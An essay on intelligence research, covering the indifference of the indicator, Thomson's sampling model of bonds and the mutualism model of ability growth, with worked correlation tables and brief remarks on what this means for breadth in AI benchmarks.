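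These are correlations between the latent (unobserved) factors, and they test whether two batteries measure the same general factor more strictly than correlations between total scores do. The correlation between two totals equals the correlation between the two general factors multiplied by each total's correlation with its own factor. With ten tests in each battery and loadings of 0.6, the totals correlate at 0.85 if the factors are identical and at 0.76 if the factors correlate at 0.9. But with six tests in each battery, the totals would correlate at 0.77 even if the factors were identical. A researcher who sees only the totals therefore can't tell a slightly different g from the same g measured with fewer tests. Adding tests also raises the correlation between totals, as Wilks's theorem implies, but it only makes the estimate of a latent correlation more precise.

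An examiner has to work with scores, however, and scores correlate less strongly. *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* compares a general score from a set of well-validated tests with one from the brief tests that volunteers in a large British health study take unsupervised. The two scores correlated at 0.83 when the brief set had 11 tests and at 0.74 when it had five. The article contrasts these correlations with the 0.99 from Minnesota, but the lower values are compatible with a single g if the brief tests measure it with considerable error.

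The Minnesota batteries were also more alike than their origins suggest. Each contained vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and figural puzzles. The researchers left out some tests that duplicated others, and added four to the Hawaii Battery so that factors they thought important would have enough indicators. The result therefore shows that one can replace nearly every test and still recover the same g if the new tests cover much the same kinds of ability.

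### The seamen and the matrix puzzles

A replication four years later, *Still just 1 g* (2008), came closer to changing the kinds of test. Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Bouchard analysed the scores of 500 Dutch seamen on five batteries, with many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The men were close in age and had a somewhat narrow range of ability, which usually weakens correlations. Even so, the general factors of four of the batteries all correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher.

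The fifth battery, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, did worse. Its four tasks all ask the test taker to find the pattern in a matrix of figures. Its general factor correlated with those of the other four batteries at 0.85 on average and 0.77 at the lowest. If the battery with the lowest correlation measured g perfectly, g would account for 59 per cent of the variance in the Cattell test's general factor, and something narrower, such as skill at matrix tasks, would account for the other 41 per cent.

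Floyd and colleagues cite this case when they argue that small batteries measure g poorly. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the battery's narrow content and suggest that a battery probably needs both verbal and figural material. Narrow content seems the better explanation, because a latent correlation already allows for what is peculiar to each test. Having few tests therefore makes the estimate less certain but should not lower it. Adding forty more matrix puzzles would have given a more precise measure of the same mixture of g and skill at matrix puzzles.

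### Small batteries drawn at random

Major's dissertation separates the effect of the number of tests from the effect of their content. Major set aside eight of the 42 Minnesota tests as probes, drew batteries of eight at random from the rest, and cut these to four tests and to two. Major then added one probe at a time, extracted a single general component from each battery, and correlated it with a g score from a hierarchical model of the full data. The last column below gives the correlation Spearman's formula predicts for tests with a loading of 0.63, which corresponds to the 40 per cent of variance the general factor typically explained in these batteries.

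| Tests, including the probe | Average correlation with g | Range | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.82 |

This close agreement supports premise 3. When tests are drawn at random from a varied pool, the specific parts cancel at about the rate Spearman's arithmetic predicts. But Major could draw at random because the pool was a complete list of 42 tests, which the Minnesota researchers had chosen to make up for other batteries' neglect of spatial ability. Eighteen of the tests load on spatial factors and 17 on verbal and scholastic ones.

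Major was more struck by the shortfall. None of the 32 combinations of nine tests correlated with g above 0.95. At a correlation of 0.81, the average for three tests, the battery and g rank about 20 in every 100 pairs of people in opposite orders. These figures probably overstate how well small batteries measure g in general, since each battery's tests also helped to define the g it was compared with, and the Minnesota tests share more variance than is usual in published research. Major, Johnson and Bouchard (2011) concluded that small models with a single factor do not adequately represent g. Johnson and Bouchard had also worked on *Just one g*, and the two papers' conclusions are compatible, because large batteries with several kinds of test converge on one factor, and a handful of tests gives a rough estimate of it.

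### How content colours the factor

Spearman's theorem treats a test's loading as a property of the test. If the loading depended heavily on the rest of the battery, the condition that two tests correlate equally with g would have no fixed meaning. In 1987, Robert Thorndike studied 65 tests that the US Army Air Forces had used to select aircrew. He formed six batteries of eight tests and inserted each of the 17 remaining tests into every battery, one at a time. The correlation between the 17 tests' loadings in one battery and their loadings in another ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.85, so a test's loading depends mostly on the test itself but partly on the rest of the battery.

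The other tests in the battery account for part of the remaining variation in a test's loading. In Major's data, a test of numerical ability had higher loadings when the battery also included a digit-memory test and a subtraction and multiplication test. Block Design, in which people copy patterns with blocks, had loadings from 0.47 to 0.93 in batteries with only two other tests.

Floyd and colleagues' own data contain a more extreme case. They used data from 1,409 adults who took the Woodcock–Johnson III, an American battery. Major points out that 43 per cent of the tests from which they formed their batteries measured verbal knowledge, reading or writing. In many of those batteries, the Verbal Comprehension test had a loading of 1 or slightly more on the general factor, which would make it identical to g. A simpler explanation is that so many verbal tests had made the general factor largely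 verbal.

Johnson (2018), in *A Tempest in A Ladle*, writes that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", and that every new battery yields a different hierarchy of specific abilities, even when the same researcher builds the model. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, wrote that the tests in a battery colour or flavour its general factor. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* notes that the US military's entrance battery relies heavily on acquired knowledge, so it may yield a different factor than a set of abstract reasoning tests would. Yet the same article accepts that general factors from large batteries correlate almost perfectly when researchers use higher-order models.

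*Just one g* is compatible with this view, which its first author holds. If g depends on which tests a battery includes, two batteries will agree when they contain similar mixtures of tests. It remains open whether the usual mixture represents everything people can do with their minds or only what test designers have chosen to include.

### Tests that fail to correlate

Spearman defended designers' practice of keeping the tests that correlate best with the rest, but this is a poor way to find out whether all tests share a factor. Suppose that 60 of every 100 mental tasks share a factor, each with a loading of 0.6, while the other 40 are unrelated to it and to one another. A designer who tries all 100 and keeps the ones that correlate will publish a battery with an average correlation of 0.36. If all 100 tasks shared the factor with the same loading, the average would also be 0.36. A reader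 who sees only the published battery cannot tell whether 60 or all 100 of the tasks share the factor.

The raw record is less tidy than textbooks suggest. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, examined an archive of hundreds of correlation matrices from intelligence research, much of which Carroll had used. They often found low, zero and negative correlations among tests that otherwise tended to correlate positively. They suggest that such tests may be "rotten apples" for designers to remove from later versions, and that a general factor may exist even if only a subset of indicators shares it. This is a reasonable defence of g as a factor, but it gives up the claim on which the reply depends, that g extends to tasks nobody has selected.

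Rowe and colleagues' work, which is mainly about the performance of small groups, shows how easily researchers can excuse low correlations by questioning the tasks. Across 12 samples of groups, 163 of 171 correlations between tasks were positive. Most of the exceptions and near-zero values came from experiments with tasks such as brainstorming, choosing between college applicants and planning a shopping trip. Success at running a simulated candy company correlated with these three tasks at 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15. Rowe and colleagues found this unsurprising, because there was little evidence that the tasks were reliable and valid for IQ testing. Yet the tasks are much more like ordinary work than a matrix puzzle is. Group data can't settle a question about individuals, but a researcher who excused low correlations between individuals' scores in this way would be arguing in a circle.

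It is fair to exclude a test that ranks people differently each time they take it, because its scores reflect mostly luck, which correlates with nothing. A test that ranks people consistently but still doesn't correlate with others should count as a counterexample. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports a possible case, a score for skills that people pick up without being aware of learning them. Most of the other cognitive measures in the study correlated moderately, and a speed score from the same task correlated at 0.33 to 0.43 with other tests of speed, but the learning score's correlations were low and non-significant. How much this matters depends on how consistently the learning score ranks people.

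A researcher can also preserve the positive manifold by defining any test that doesn't correlate with the others as non-cognitive. Major left the Comprehensive Ability Battery's test of aesthetic judgment out of the analysis, as earlier studies of the Minnesota data had done, on the grounds that it was not relevant to cognitive ability. That may be right, but people ask AI for help choosing the better of two designs, and an evaluator interested in everything people might ask for can't exclude that task because it is classed as non-cognitive.

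### Attempts to escape g

Defenders of g have a good answer to the charge of circularity. If the positive manifold were only a product of selection, designers who set out to measure something else should have avoided it easily. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* lists some who failed. The Defining Issues Test, meant to measure moral reasoning, turned out to be a moderately good test of verbal intelligence. Literacy tests also load highly on g, and in American samples they do not seem to measure anything distinct from intelligence. Designers based the Cognitive Assessment System on a theory of four separate mental processes, yet in 2001 Timothy Keith and colleagues found that its general factor correlated at 0.98 with that of the Woodcock–Johnson.

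Two of the Minnesota batteries were designed to test separate primary abilities, so their designers had little reason to favour tests that overlapped. The tests correlated anyway, which also makes it hard to believe that the choice of tests produced the whole positive manifold.

Creativity tests fit the answer less well. Their correlations with intelligence tests are often only 0.10 to 0.30. In a classic study, Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan tested 151 fifth-graders and found average correlations of 0.41 among creativity tests, 0.51 among intelligence tests and 0.09 between the two kinds of test. Given these averages, the formula for two batteries with no tests in common limits the correlation between a creativity total and an intelligence total to about 0.20, however many tests of each kind the children took. Some later studies have found stronger links, especially with working memory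 and mental speed, and researchers still dispute how much of the weakness in the correlations is due to measurement.

The failed attempts to devise cognitive tests that do not correlate with g therefore show that a positive correlation is hard to avoid, but not that it is usually large. A task with a loading of 0.2 would still fit the principle that every cognitive task loads on g "to some extent", although g would account for 4 per cent of the variance. Nearly all the attempts also used tests that one person can finish in a sitting, so they provide little evidence about tasks that take months, such as bringing up a difficult child or running a business.

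### From tasks to kinds of task

What a battery must include follows from a small extension of Spearman's arithmetic. Suppose that each score contains g with a loading L, a part common to all tests of the same kind with a loading M, and a part peculiar to the test, and that these parts are independent. If a battery has m kinds of test and n tests of each kind, its total correlates with g at

√( L² / (L² + M²/m + (1 − L² − M²)/(mn)) ).

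Adding tests of any kind shrinks the last term in the denominator, but M²/m shrinks only when the battery includes more kinds of test. The table uses the loadings from the earlier example of a shared format, L = 0.6 and M = 0.4, and divides 24 tests among different numbers of kinds.

| Kinds | Tests of each kind | Correlation with g | Limit with endless tests of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
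| 3 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A battery of six tests, each of a different kind, correlates with g at 0.88, which is higher than any number of tests of a single kind can reach. So a battery is diverse if it covers many kinds of task. A large battery can still be narrow, as a collection of AI benchmarks may be if they all consist of short questions. A few tasks of each kind are enough, and it matters little which ones.

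To spread tests over kinds of ability, though, the examiner needs some idea of what the kinds are, and psychologists have not agreed on them. The widely used Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has about ten broad abilities. Johnson and Bouchard's rival model has three at the corresponding level (verbal, perceptual and image rotation), with eight narrower ones below them. Johnson notes that Carroll, despite all those data sets, could not find the natural boundaries between specific abilities or settle how many levels of ability there are.

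A rough classification may be enough for the abilities that researchers have already studied. If an examiner splits one spatial ability into two, the battery will contain a few too many spatial tests, and the total score will barely change. Leaving out a whole kind of ability is more serious. An examiner who suspects an omission can write several tests of the suspected kind, give them alongside the battery, and compare the correlations between the two sets with the correlations within each. Wallach and Kogan's figures allow this comparison for creativity. But somebody must first think of the missing kind, and factor analysis can't reveal a kind of task that nobody has made into a test, because it relies on existing tests.

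## Thomson's sampling model

Whether an untried kind of task would correlate with a battery depends on why the tests in the battery correlate with one another. Spearman thought a single factor enters into all of them. In 1914 Godfrey Thomson, who taught at Armstrong College in Newcastle, worked out a different explanation, in which each test draws on many small elements and the tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. War work delayed publication by two years.

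### Ten tests made of dice

Spearman's evidence for g at the time was a pattern in tables of correlations known as a hierarchy. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor, so any two columns of the table are proportional to each other. According to *The Theory of General Ability*, a chapter in the textbook *The Essentials of Mental Measurement*, Spearman was right that a general factor would produce a hierarchy, but he also took a hierarchy as proof of a general factor. He did so because he expected factors that entered only some of the tests to produce blocks of high correlations among tests that shared a factor and low correlations everywhere else.

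Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this is true only if the factors do not overlap. One factor might enter tests a, b and c while another enters c, d and e, so that c contains both. To keep psychology out of the argument, he let each die stand for a factor and the total of several dice stand for a boy's score on a test. Two tests correlate if some of the dice count towards both. Test d, for instance, used 20 dice and test e used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was

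5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24.

In general, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two totals.

Thomson built ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none counted towards more than five. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. Spearman's criterion required the columns of the resulting table to correlate at 1.00 after a correction for sampling error, and the correlations averaged 1.04. Anyone who did not know that the scores came from dice would have counted the table as further evidence for g.

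The criterion could be applied to only four of the 45 pairs of columns, because sampling error was too large in the rest. The sample of 36 boys was small, but most of Spearman's own samples were no larger, and Thomson showed that a moderately larger one would not have helped. He compared his design with ten tests that did share a general factor, made up of 19 dice. The theoretical correlations in the two designs differed by an average of only 0.016, and he estimated that telling them apart would require more than a thousand test takers.

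Thomson concluded that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question". He admitted that he had arranged the overlaps on purpose, but argued that this arrangement and many others like it would satisfy Spearman's criterion.

### Bonds drawn at random

In the mature version of Thomson's model, the mind holds N small elements, which he called bonds, and tests overlap by chance in the bonds they draw. Thomson never committed to a definition of a bond, but he listed inherited genes, acquired information, practised skills and "little habits of thought" among the things on which success at a test depends. In the simplest version, every bond varies equally from person to person, and a person's strengths in different bonds are independent. Test i draws each bond with probability pᵢ, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in the bonds drawn.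 Thomson called a test rich if it draws a large share of the bonds.

The correlation follows from the rule for dice. Test i draws about pᵢN bonds and test j about pⱼN. If the draws are independent, any given bond is in both with probability pᵢpⱼ, so the tests share about pᵢpⱼN bonds. Their expected correlation is therefore

pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

With 100 bonds, a test with p = 0.64 draws 64 of them and a test with p = 0.36 draws 36. The tests share 23.04 bonds on average, which gives a correlation of 23.04 / √(64 × 36) = 0.48. The formula gives the same result, √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48.

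In an actual draw, the correlation will typically differ from this figure by about 0.05 with 100 bonds and by about 0.005 with 10,000. So if the mind has a great many bonds, the shares alone determine the correlations almost exactly.

The model's counterpart to g is the sum of a person's strengths in all 100 bonds. The richer test correlates with this sum at 64/√(64 × 100) = 0.8 and the other test at 0.6, and 0.8 × 0.6 is again 0.48. A test's loading on g is thus the square root of the share of the pool it uses.

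### Why the tetrad difference vanishes

By 1927 Spearman had replaced the comparison of columns with the tetrad difference, which is zero when a single factor accounts for all the correlations. It is also zero for tests that sample at random from Thomson's pool. Suppose tests a, b, c and d draw 64, 36, 49 and 25 per cent of the pool. Then a and c correlate at 0.56, b and d at 0.30, a and d at 0.40, and b and c at 0.42, so the tetrad difference is 0.56 × 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0. The same holds for any four shares, because both products equal the square root of the product of the shares. Spearman's test for a single factor therefore gives the same result whether the tests share one ability or draw at random on thousands of independent ones.

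A simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) shows how closely many independent abilities can resemble a single general factor. It gave 1,000 imaginary people 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, 500 of which formed a common pool. Only three abilities happened to enter all 11 tests, yet a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical test did not reject a one-factor model. Over a thousand repetitions with new draws, the factor accounted for an average of 29 per cent of the variance.

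A theorem supported Spearman, however. Every score can be divided into a general part and a specific part that is independent of all the others if and only if all the tetrad differences vanish. His ally J. C. M. Garnett showed that this holds for Thomson's scores too, and that the division is unique. Each of Thomson's elements then contains a little of g and a little of the specific factors. The argument that Spearman reversed is therefore valid in both directions as a claim about how the scores can be described, but it does not show that the general part corresponds to a single thing in the mind.

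### Replies to Thomson

Spearman found the criticism exasperating. He complained in a 1930 memoir that his opponents had first said the hierarchy did not occur, and that Thomson then announced it could not help occurring (quoted in Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008, *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike*).

He objected that the model would make everyone equal, and he considered this conclusive. If each person throws a fair die for each of very many elements, good and bad throws will nearly cancel, and people's totals will hardly differ. The spread does shrink relative to the average. The total of 100 dice averages 350 and typically varies by about 5 per cent, while the total of 10,000 dice varies by only half of one per cent. But a test score has no natural zero, and an examiner can set questions at a level where half of one per cent decides who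 passes. Correlations also do not depend on the size of the spread.

Thomson answered that people might differ in the average level or quality of their bonds. This weakens his case, because if some people have generally better bonds, strength in one bond predicts strength in another, and the model has a general factor of the kind it was meant to replace.

The dispute resurfaced in 2025, when a journal's editors invited a commentary on a paper by Deary, Brett, Anthony and Lawn. In that commentary, *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that Thomson assumed what he claimed to explain away. If every bond can contribute to every test, then each bond is a small piece of general ability, and the whole pool is g. The laws of chance make the tetrads vanish only if there is such a pool and each test has a fixed richness, which amounts to a loading. Tredoux adds that the model doesn't explain how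 bonds would cooperate. The steps of a complex problem depend on one another, so something must divide up the work and combine the results, and recruiting more bonds will not do that.

Tredoux is right that the mature model depends mostly on the open pool. The criticism applies less well to the dice of 1916, none of which could enter more than half the tests. Even in the mature model, a pool of independent pieces would respond differently to training or injury than a single quantity would, although both accounts predict the same correlations at one moment. If practice strengthens ten of the 100 bonds, a test that uses none of those ten gains nothing, whereas an increase in Spearman's mental energy would help on every test.

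In the 1950 edition of his main book, Thomson wrote that the two sides would agree if everyone admitted that factors were only statistical coefficients, possibly no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index. He allowed that g might still be "useful and influential in the lives of men". The passage does not appear in the next edition, published a year later.

### Evidence beyond the correlations

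Since tetrads cannot be used to settle the matter, Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck looked for other evidence against the model. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) summarizes three objections. Some very narrow tests have high loadings. Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning one's memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes a very specific deficit, whereas the model can predict a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust.

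Narrow tests with high loadings are the hardest for Thomson's model to explain, because a loading of 0.8 means that a test uses 64 per cent of the pool of bonds. Since nobody can count bonds, a defender could explain away any result by saying that a simple task may draw on more of the mind than it appears to. Jensen also complained that the theory was too vague to refute directly.

The digit tests are less of a problem for Thomson's model. If repeating digits forwards uses ten bonds, and repeating them backwards uses the same ten and 90 more, the correlation between the tests is 10/√(10 × 100) = 0.32, even though the backwards test uses every bond that the forwards test does. But this explanation requires giving up the assumption that tests draw their bonds independently.

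Evidence from brain damage counts against a uniform pool of bonds more than against the general idea of sampling. If bonds that work together lie close together in the brain, an injury can destroy one group and spare the rest. Researchers have used this kind of evidence on both sides. Willerman and Bailey (1987), in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*, concluded from the independence of some abilities that the theory was "probably wrong". *g, a Statistical Myth* cites specific deficits to support a view in which the mind has many specialized parts and almost any meaningful task uses many of them. This view is closer to Thomson's than to Spearman's.

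Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) began the modern revival of the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. They showed that Thomson's model can't be distinguished statistically from Spearman's, and argued that it is just as plausible biologically. *Measuring mental capacity* then showed how to fit the model to data and estimate a person's capacity from test scores. In this version, people with more bonds have more capacity. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, object that the bonds still have no connection to any known psychological process, which limits the model's usefulness.

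*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, suggests a check that does not rely on correlations. If everyone's scores were plotted without noise, with one axis for each test, a single factor would put all the points on a line, while thousands of bonds could put them anywhere. This check might rule out a theory in which everything except g is noise, but not Spearman's theory, because he gave each test a lasting specific factor, and those factors would also scatter the points in every direction.

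### A new task and a single pool

Predicting performance on an untried task depends more on what the pool of bonds looks like than on which model is true. If each test in a battery draws 36 bonds at random from a pool of 100, any two tests correlate at about 0.36, and each has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor. A new task that also draws 36 bonds at random will have the same loading and correlations, whatever its content. The indifference of the indicator then holds even though the mind contains no general ability in Spearman's sense.

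The indifference of the indicator holds in this model because the battery reaches almost the whole pool of bonds. One test leaves 64 per cent of the bonds untouched, but ten tests leave only 0.64¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. The examiner has sampled a tiny part of the task space but nearly all of the bonds, without knowing what they are. This explains better than the cancelling of specific factors why a battery might not need to cover the task space, and it also shows when the principle would fail.

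Spearman's condition on loadings still applies with a single pool of bonds, since a task that uses only one of the 100 bonds has a loading of just 0.1.

### Clusters and new bonds

The next table uses the same battery but varies the new task. The last column gives the task's correlation with the total of the 100 bonds the battery draws on. This correlation is the upper limit for the prediction, however many more tests from that pool are added.

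| New task | Bonds from the battery's pool | Other bonds | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws on the same pool | 36 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Draws half its bonds from another cluster | 18 | 18 | 0.30 |
| Draws only on another cluster | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Draws on a pool that has doubled | 36 | 36 | 0.42 |
| Draws on a pool that has quadrupled | 36 | 108 | 0.30 |

Suppose first that the mind has two clusters of 100 bonds, and that every test in the battery draws on the first. The tests correlate with one another at 0.36 and the tetrad differences vanish, as they would if there were only one pool. The examiner therefore can't tell from the results that the score is useless for predicting tasks from the second cluster. This means the battery's coverage matters again, but only its coverage of the clusters. If the examiner keeps adding tests in equal numbers from both clusters, the total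 can correlate at up to 0.42 with a task from either one, instead of 0.60 with one kind and zero with the other.

With clusters this separate, tests from different clusters would have zero correlation, which the positive manifold makes unlikely in people. If each test instead draws 30 bonds from its own cluster and six from the other, tests from the same cluster correlate at 0.26 and tests from different clusters at 0.10. Every correlation is then positive, but two infinitely long batteries, one built around each cluster, would correlate at only 0.38.

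In this case the tetrad difference can reveal the clusters, but only if the examiner already has tests from both. With two tests from each, it can be as large as 0.26² − 0.10², or about 0.06, whereas a single pool would give zero. Real intelligence batteries show departures of this kind. According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, the biggest problem with Thomson's model is that its general factor is too strong, since the model easily passes tests for a single factor that real batteries fail. Conway and colleagues criticize the traditional model for having no place for broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability. Both criticisms suggest that if people do have bonds, the bonds are clustered. Process overlap theory, a recent sampling model that Conway and colleagues favour, drops random sampling partly for this reason.

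A growing pool is harder to deal with, because tests chosen today cannot include bonds that do not exist yet. Thomson's list of ingredients implies some growth, since people go on acquiring information and skills. Green's complaint about new "universes of activity" was essentially that the pool grows, and Spearman's reply that nobody enters a new universe amounts to saying that it is fixed. In the table, a task that draws 36 per cent of a pool twice the original size has 36 old bonds and 36 new ones, and its highest possible correlation with the battery falls from 0.60 to 0.42. A task made up only of new bonds would not correlate with the battery at all.

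However, a task space can grow without the pool of elements growing. Writing a proof in the style of a Shakespeare play was a new task for ChatGPT, but it may have used only elements that separate tests of mathematics and verse would also have sampled. If the skills of AI models are anything like bonds, the objection from unbounded task spaces holds only if new tasks keep drawing on new elements.

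An evaluator could look for such elements, but would need at least two new tasks. A single task from the doubled pool, tested alongside the old battery, looks like an ordinary test with a loading of 0.42. Every tetrad difference that includes it is still zero, so the evaluator would attribute the rest of its variance to a specific factor. The loadings of two such tasks predict a correlation of 0.18, but the tasks correlate at 0.36 because they share new bonds as well as old ones.

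All these figures assume that strength in the new bonds is unrelated to strength in the old ones. If people who are strong in the old bonds acquire new skills more easily, even a task that uses only new bonds could correlate with the old battery. Thomson's model cannot show whether they do, because it describes a pool of bonds at one moment and not how people acquired it.

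## Mutualism and process overlap

We need a model of how abilities grow to find out whether people who are strong in old skills also acquire new ones more easily. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues borrowed one from ecology in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. Clean water, fish and plants may tend to go together across a set of lakes because each helps the others thrive, so an ecologist need not look for a "lake factor" to explain the pattern. Mental abilities could work the same way. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make more efficient use of memory.

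In this model, called mutualism, each ability i has a level xᵢ, which changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ · Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

The left side is how fast the ability grows. The first term on the right is how fast it would grow on its own. This growth starts slowly, speeds up as the ability builds on itself, and stops at a limit Kᵢ, which stands for constraints such as the size and speed of the relevant part of the brain. The growth rate aᵢ determines how quickly this happens. The second term is the help from all the other abilities, where the coupling Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Limits, growth rates and starting levels differ from person to person and are unrelated to one another, while the couplings are the same for everyone.

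Growth stops when the two terms cancel, which happens at

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

An adult's level in an ability is therefore the limit for that ability plus whatever the other abilities contribute. It does not depend on starting levels or growth rates. This fits an old finding by Nancy Bayley that children's test results in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their results at 18.

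### Ten abilities with independent limits

Suppose that people have ten abilities, that the ten limits are independent and equally variable, and that every ability adds a fraction m of its level to every other. Let S be the sum of a person's ten limits. Solving the ten equations together makes each level proportional to

Kᵢ + cS, where c = m/(1 − 9m).

Kᵢ matters mainly to one ability, but S enters all ten. The correlation between any two abilities is therefore

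(2c + 10c²) / (1 + 2c + 10c²).

The last column of the table shows how much raising the limit of one ability raises each of the other abilities, as a percentage of the rise in the first ability.

| Coupling m | Average level ÷ average limit | Correlation | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.21 | 8% |
| 0.08 | 3.6 | 0.58 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.92 | 50% |

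Small couplings produce large correlations because the abilities reinforce one another in loops. Memory helps reasoning, which helps vocabulary, which helps memory. If m reaches 1/9, growth never stops, a result that the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction".

There is no common cause here. S is only the sum of ten unrelated limits, so two people can have the same S for different reasons, one because of an exceptional limit for memory and the other because of one for language. Yet a single factor fits these correlations perfectly, with every loading equal to 0.46 when m is 0.05 and 0.76 when m is 0.08. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities and a coupling of 0.05, and got correlations of about 0.5 and one dominant factor. They got almost the same result when they removed the couplings and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a general ability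 would. The positive manifold also remained when they drew the couplings at random and about a fifth of them were negative.

### Following people over time

Since one round of testing cannot separate these explanations, researchers have tested the same people repeatedly to see whether a high level in one ability predicts later growth in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on word definitions and matrix puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. They compared three models. In the first, all growth comes through a general factor. In the second, based on investment theory, reasoning helps vocabulary grow but not the reverse. In the third, each ability helps the other grow. The third model fitted far better, with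 a chi-square misfit of 0.1, compared with 30.1 for the general factor model and 26.3 for the investment model, though it had one extra parameter.

The team predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger children, whose abilities change faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, confirmed this with children tested at about ages six, seven and eight. Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning*, used a picture-vocabulary test and a block-pattern task. Their sample included 129 children with a language disorder, and the coupling was as strong in these children as in the others. The table gives the standardized effect of the starting level in one ability on the later gain in the other. Where it gives two figures, they are for successive intervals.

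| Study | People | Ages | Vocabulary on reasoning gain | Reasoning on vocabulary gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, 2017 | 785 | 14–25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues, 2019 | 227 | 6–8 | 0.33, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.28 |
| Griffiths and colleagues, 2022 | 501 | 7–13 | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.29 |

The agreement is good, but the effects are modest. In the first study, the starting level in one ability accounted for 4 per cent of the differences in reasoning gains and 2 per cent of the differences in vocabulary gains.

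These results do not rule out a common cause. Suppose that a general ability drives all growth and that each test measures it imperfectly. The vocabulary score then contains information about general ability that the reasoning score misses, so it will help predict gains in reasoning even if knowing words does not improve reasoning. Kievit and colleagues partly addressed this problem in 2019. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which a general factor produced the growth, and their method correctly preferred the general-factor model in 999. But a theory like Spearman's also has specific factors, which could develop at their own pace, and two tests are too few to examine that version properly. According to the 2017 paper, a general factor and mutual growth most likely work together, with mutual growth amplifying differences already present in early childhood. That seems the most sensible reading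 of the evidence.

Coupling is also not universal. Griffiths and colleagues cite work by Emilio Ferrer and others in which reading and IQ improved each other in typical readers, but reading did not improve IQ in poor readers. *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills is correlated, but not coupled* (Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues, 2022) followed infants, some of them with developmental delays. Improvements in the two skills were correlated, but neither skill drove the other. A study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported that associative learning and fluid intelligence reinforce each other, but *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) disputed that conclusion after simulated reanalyses.

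### Objections to mutual growth

If abilities start out independent and become correlated by helping one another, correlations should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested this and reported that the general factor is already fairly stable between the ages of two and a half and ten. A defender of mutualism can answer that the strengthening happens earlier. Correlations between tests are much lower at seven and twelve months than in older children, and in the Amsterdam simulations, raising the coupling from 0.05 to 0.065 brought the correlations to full strength before the average level had begun to rise. This answer is legitimate, but a theory that can place the change at almost any age is hard to refute. Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), in *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, concede that there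 is no unambiguous evidence that the positive manifold either strengthens or weakens with age.

Training experiments seem to offer a more direct test, because practice in one ability should benefit the others. In people such transfer is often weak and limited to related abilities. In 2017 van der Maas and colleagues replied that the model needs only sparse and weak couplings. The spillover column partly supports this. With ten abilities and a correlation of 0.21, a gain of ten points in one ability would raise each of the others by less than one point, which a small experiment could easily miss. At a correlation of 0.58 it would raise them by more than two points, and repeated failures to find that would begin to count against the model. However, practice that raises an ability's level without raising its limit has no lasting effect in the model, on that ability or any other.

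Mutualism fits the evidence from brain damage better than Thomson's theory of bonds does. Two abilities may have supported each other's development but depend on separate mechanisms in adulthood, so an injury can destroy one and spare the other even though they correlate highly across people.

### Executive processes as a bottleneck

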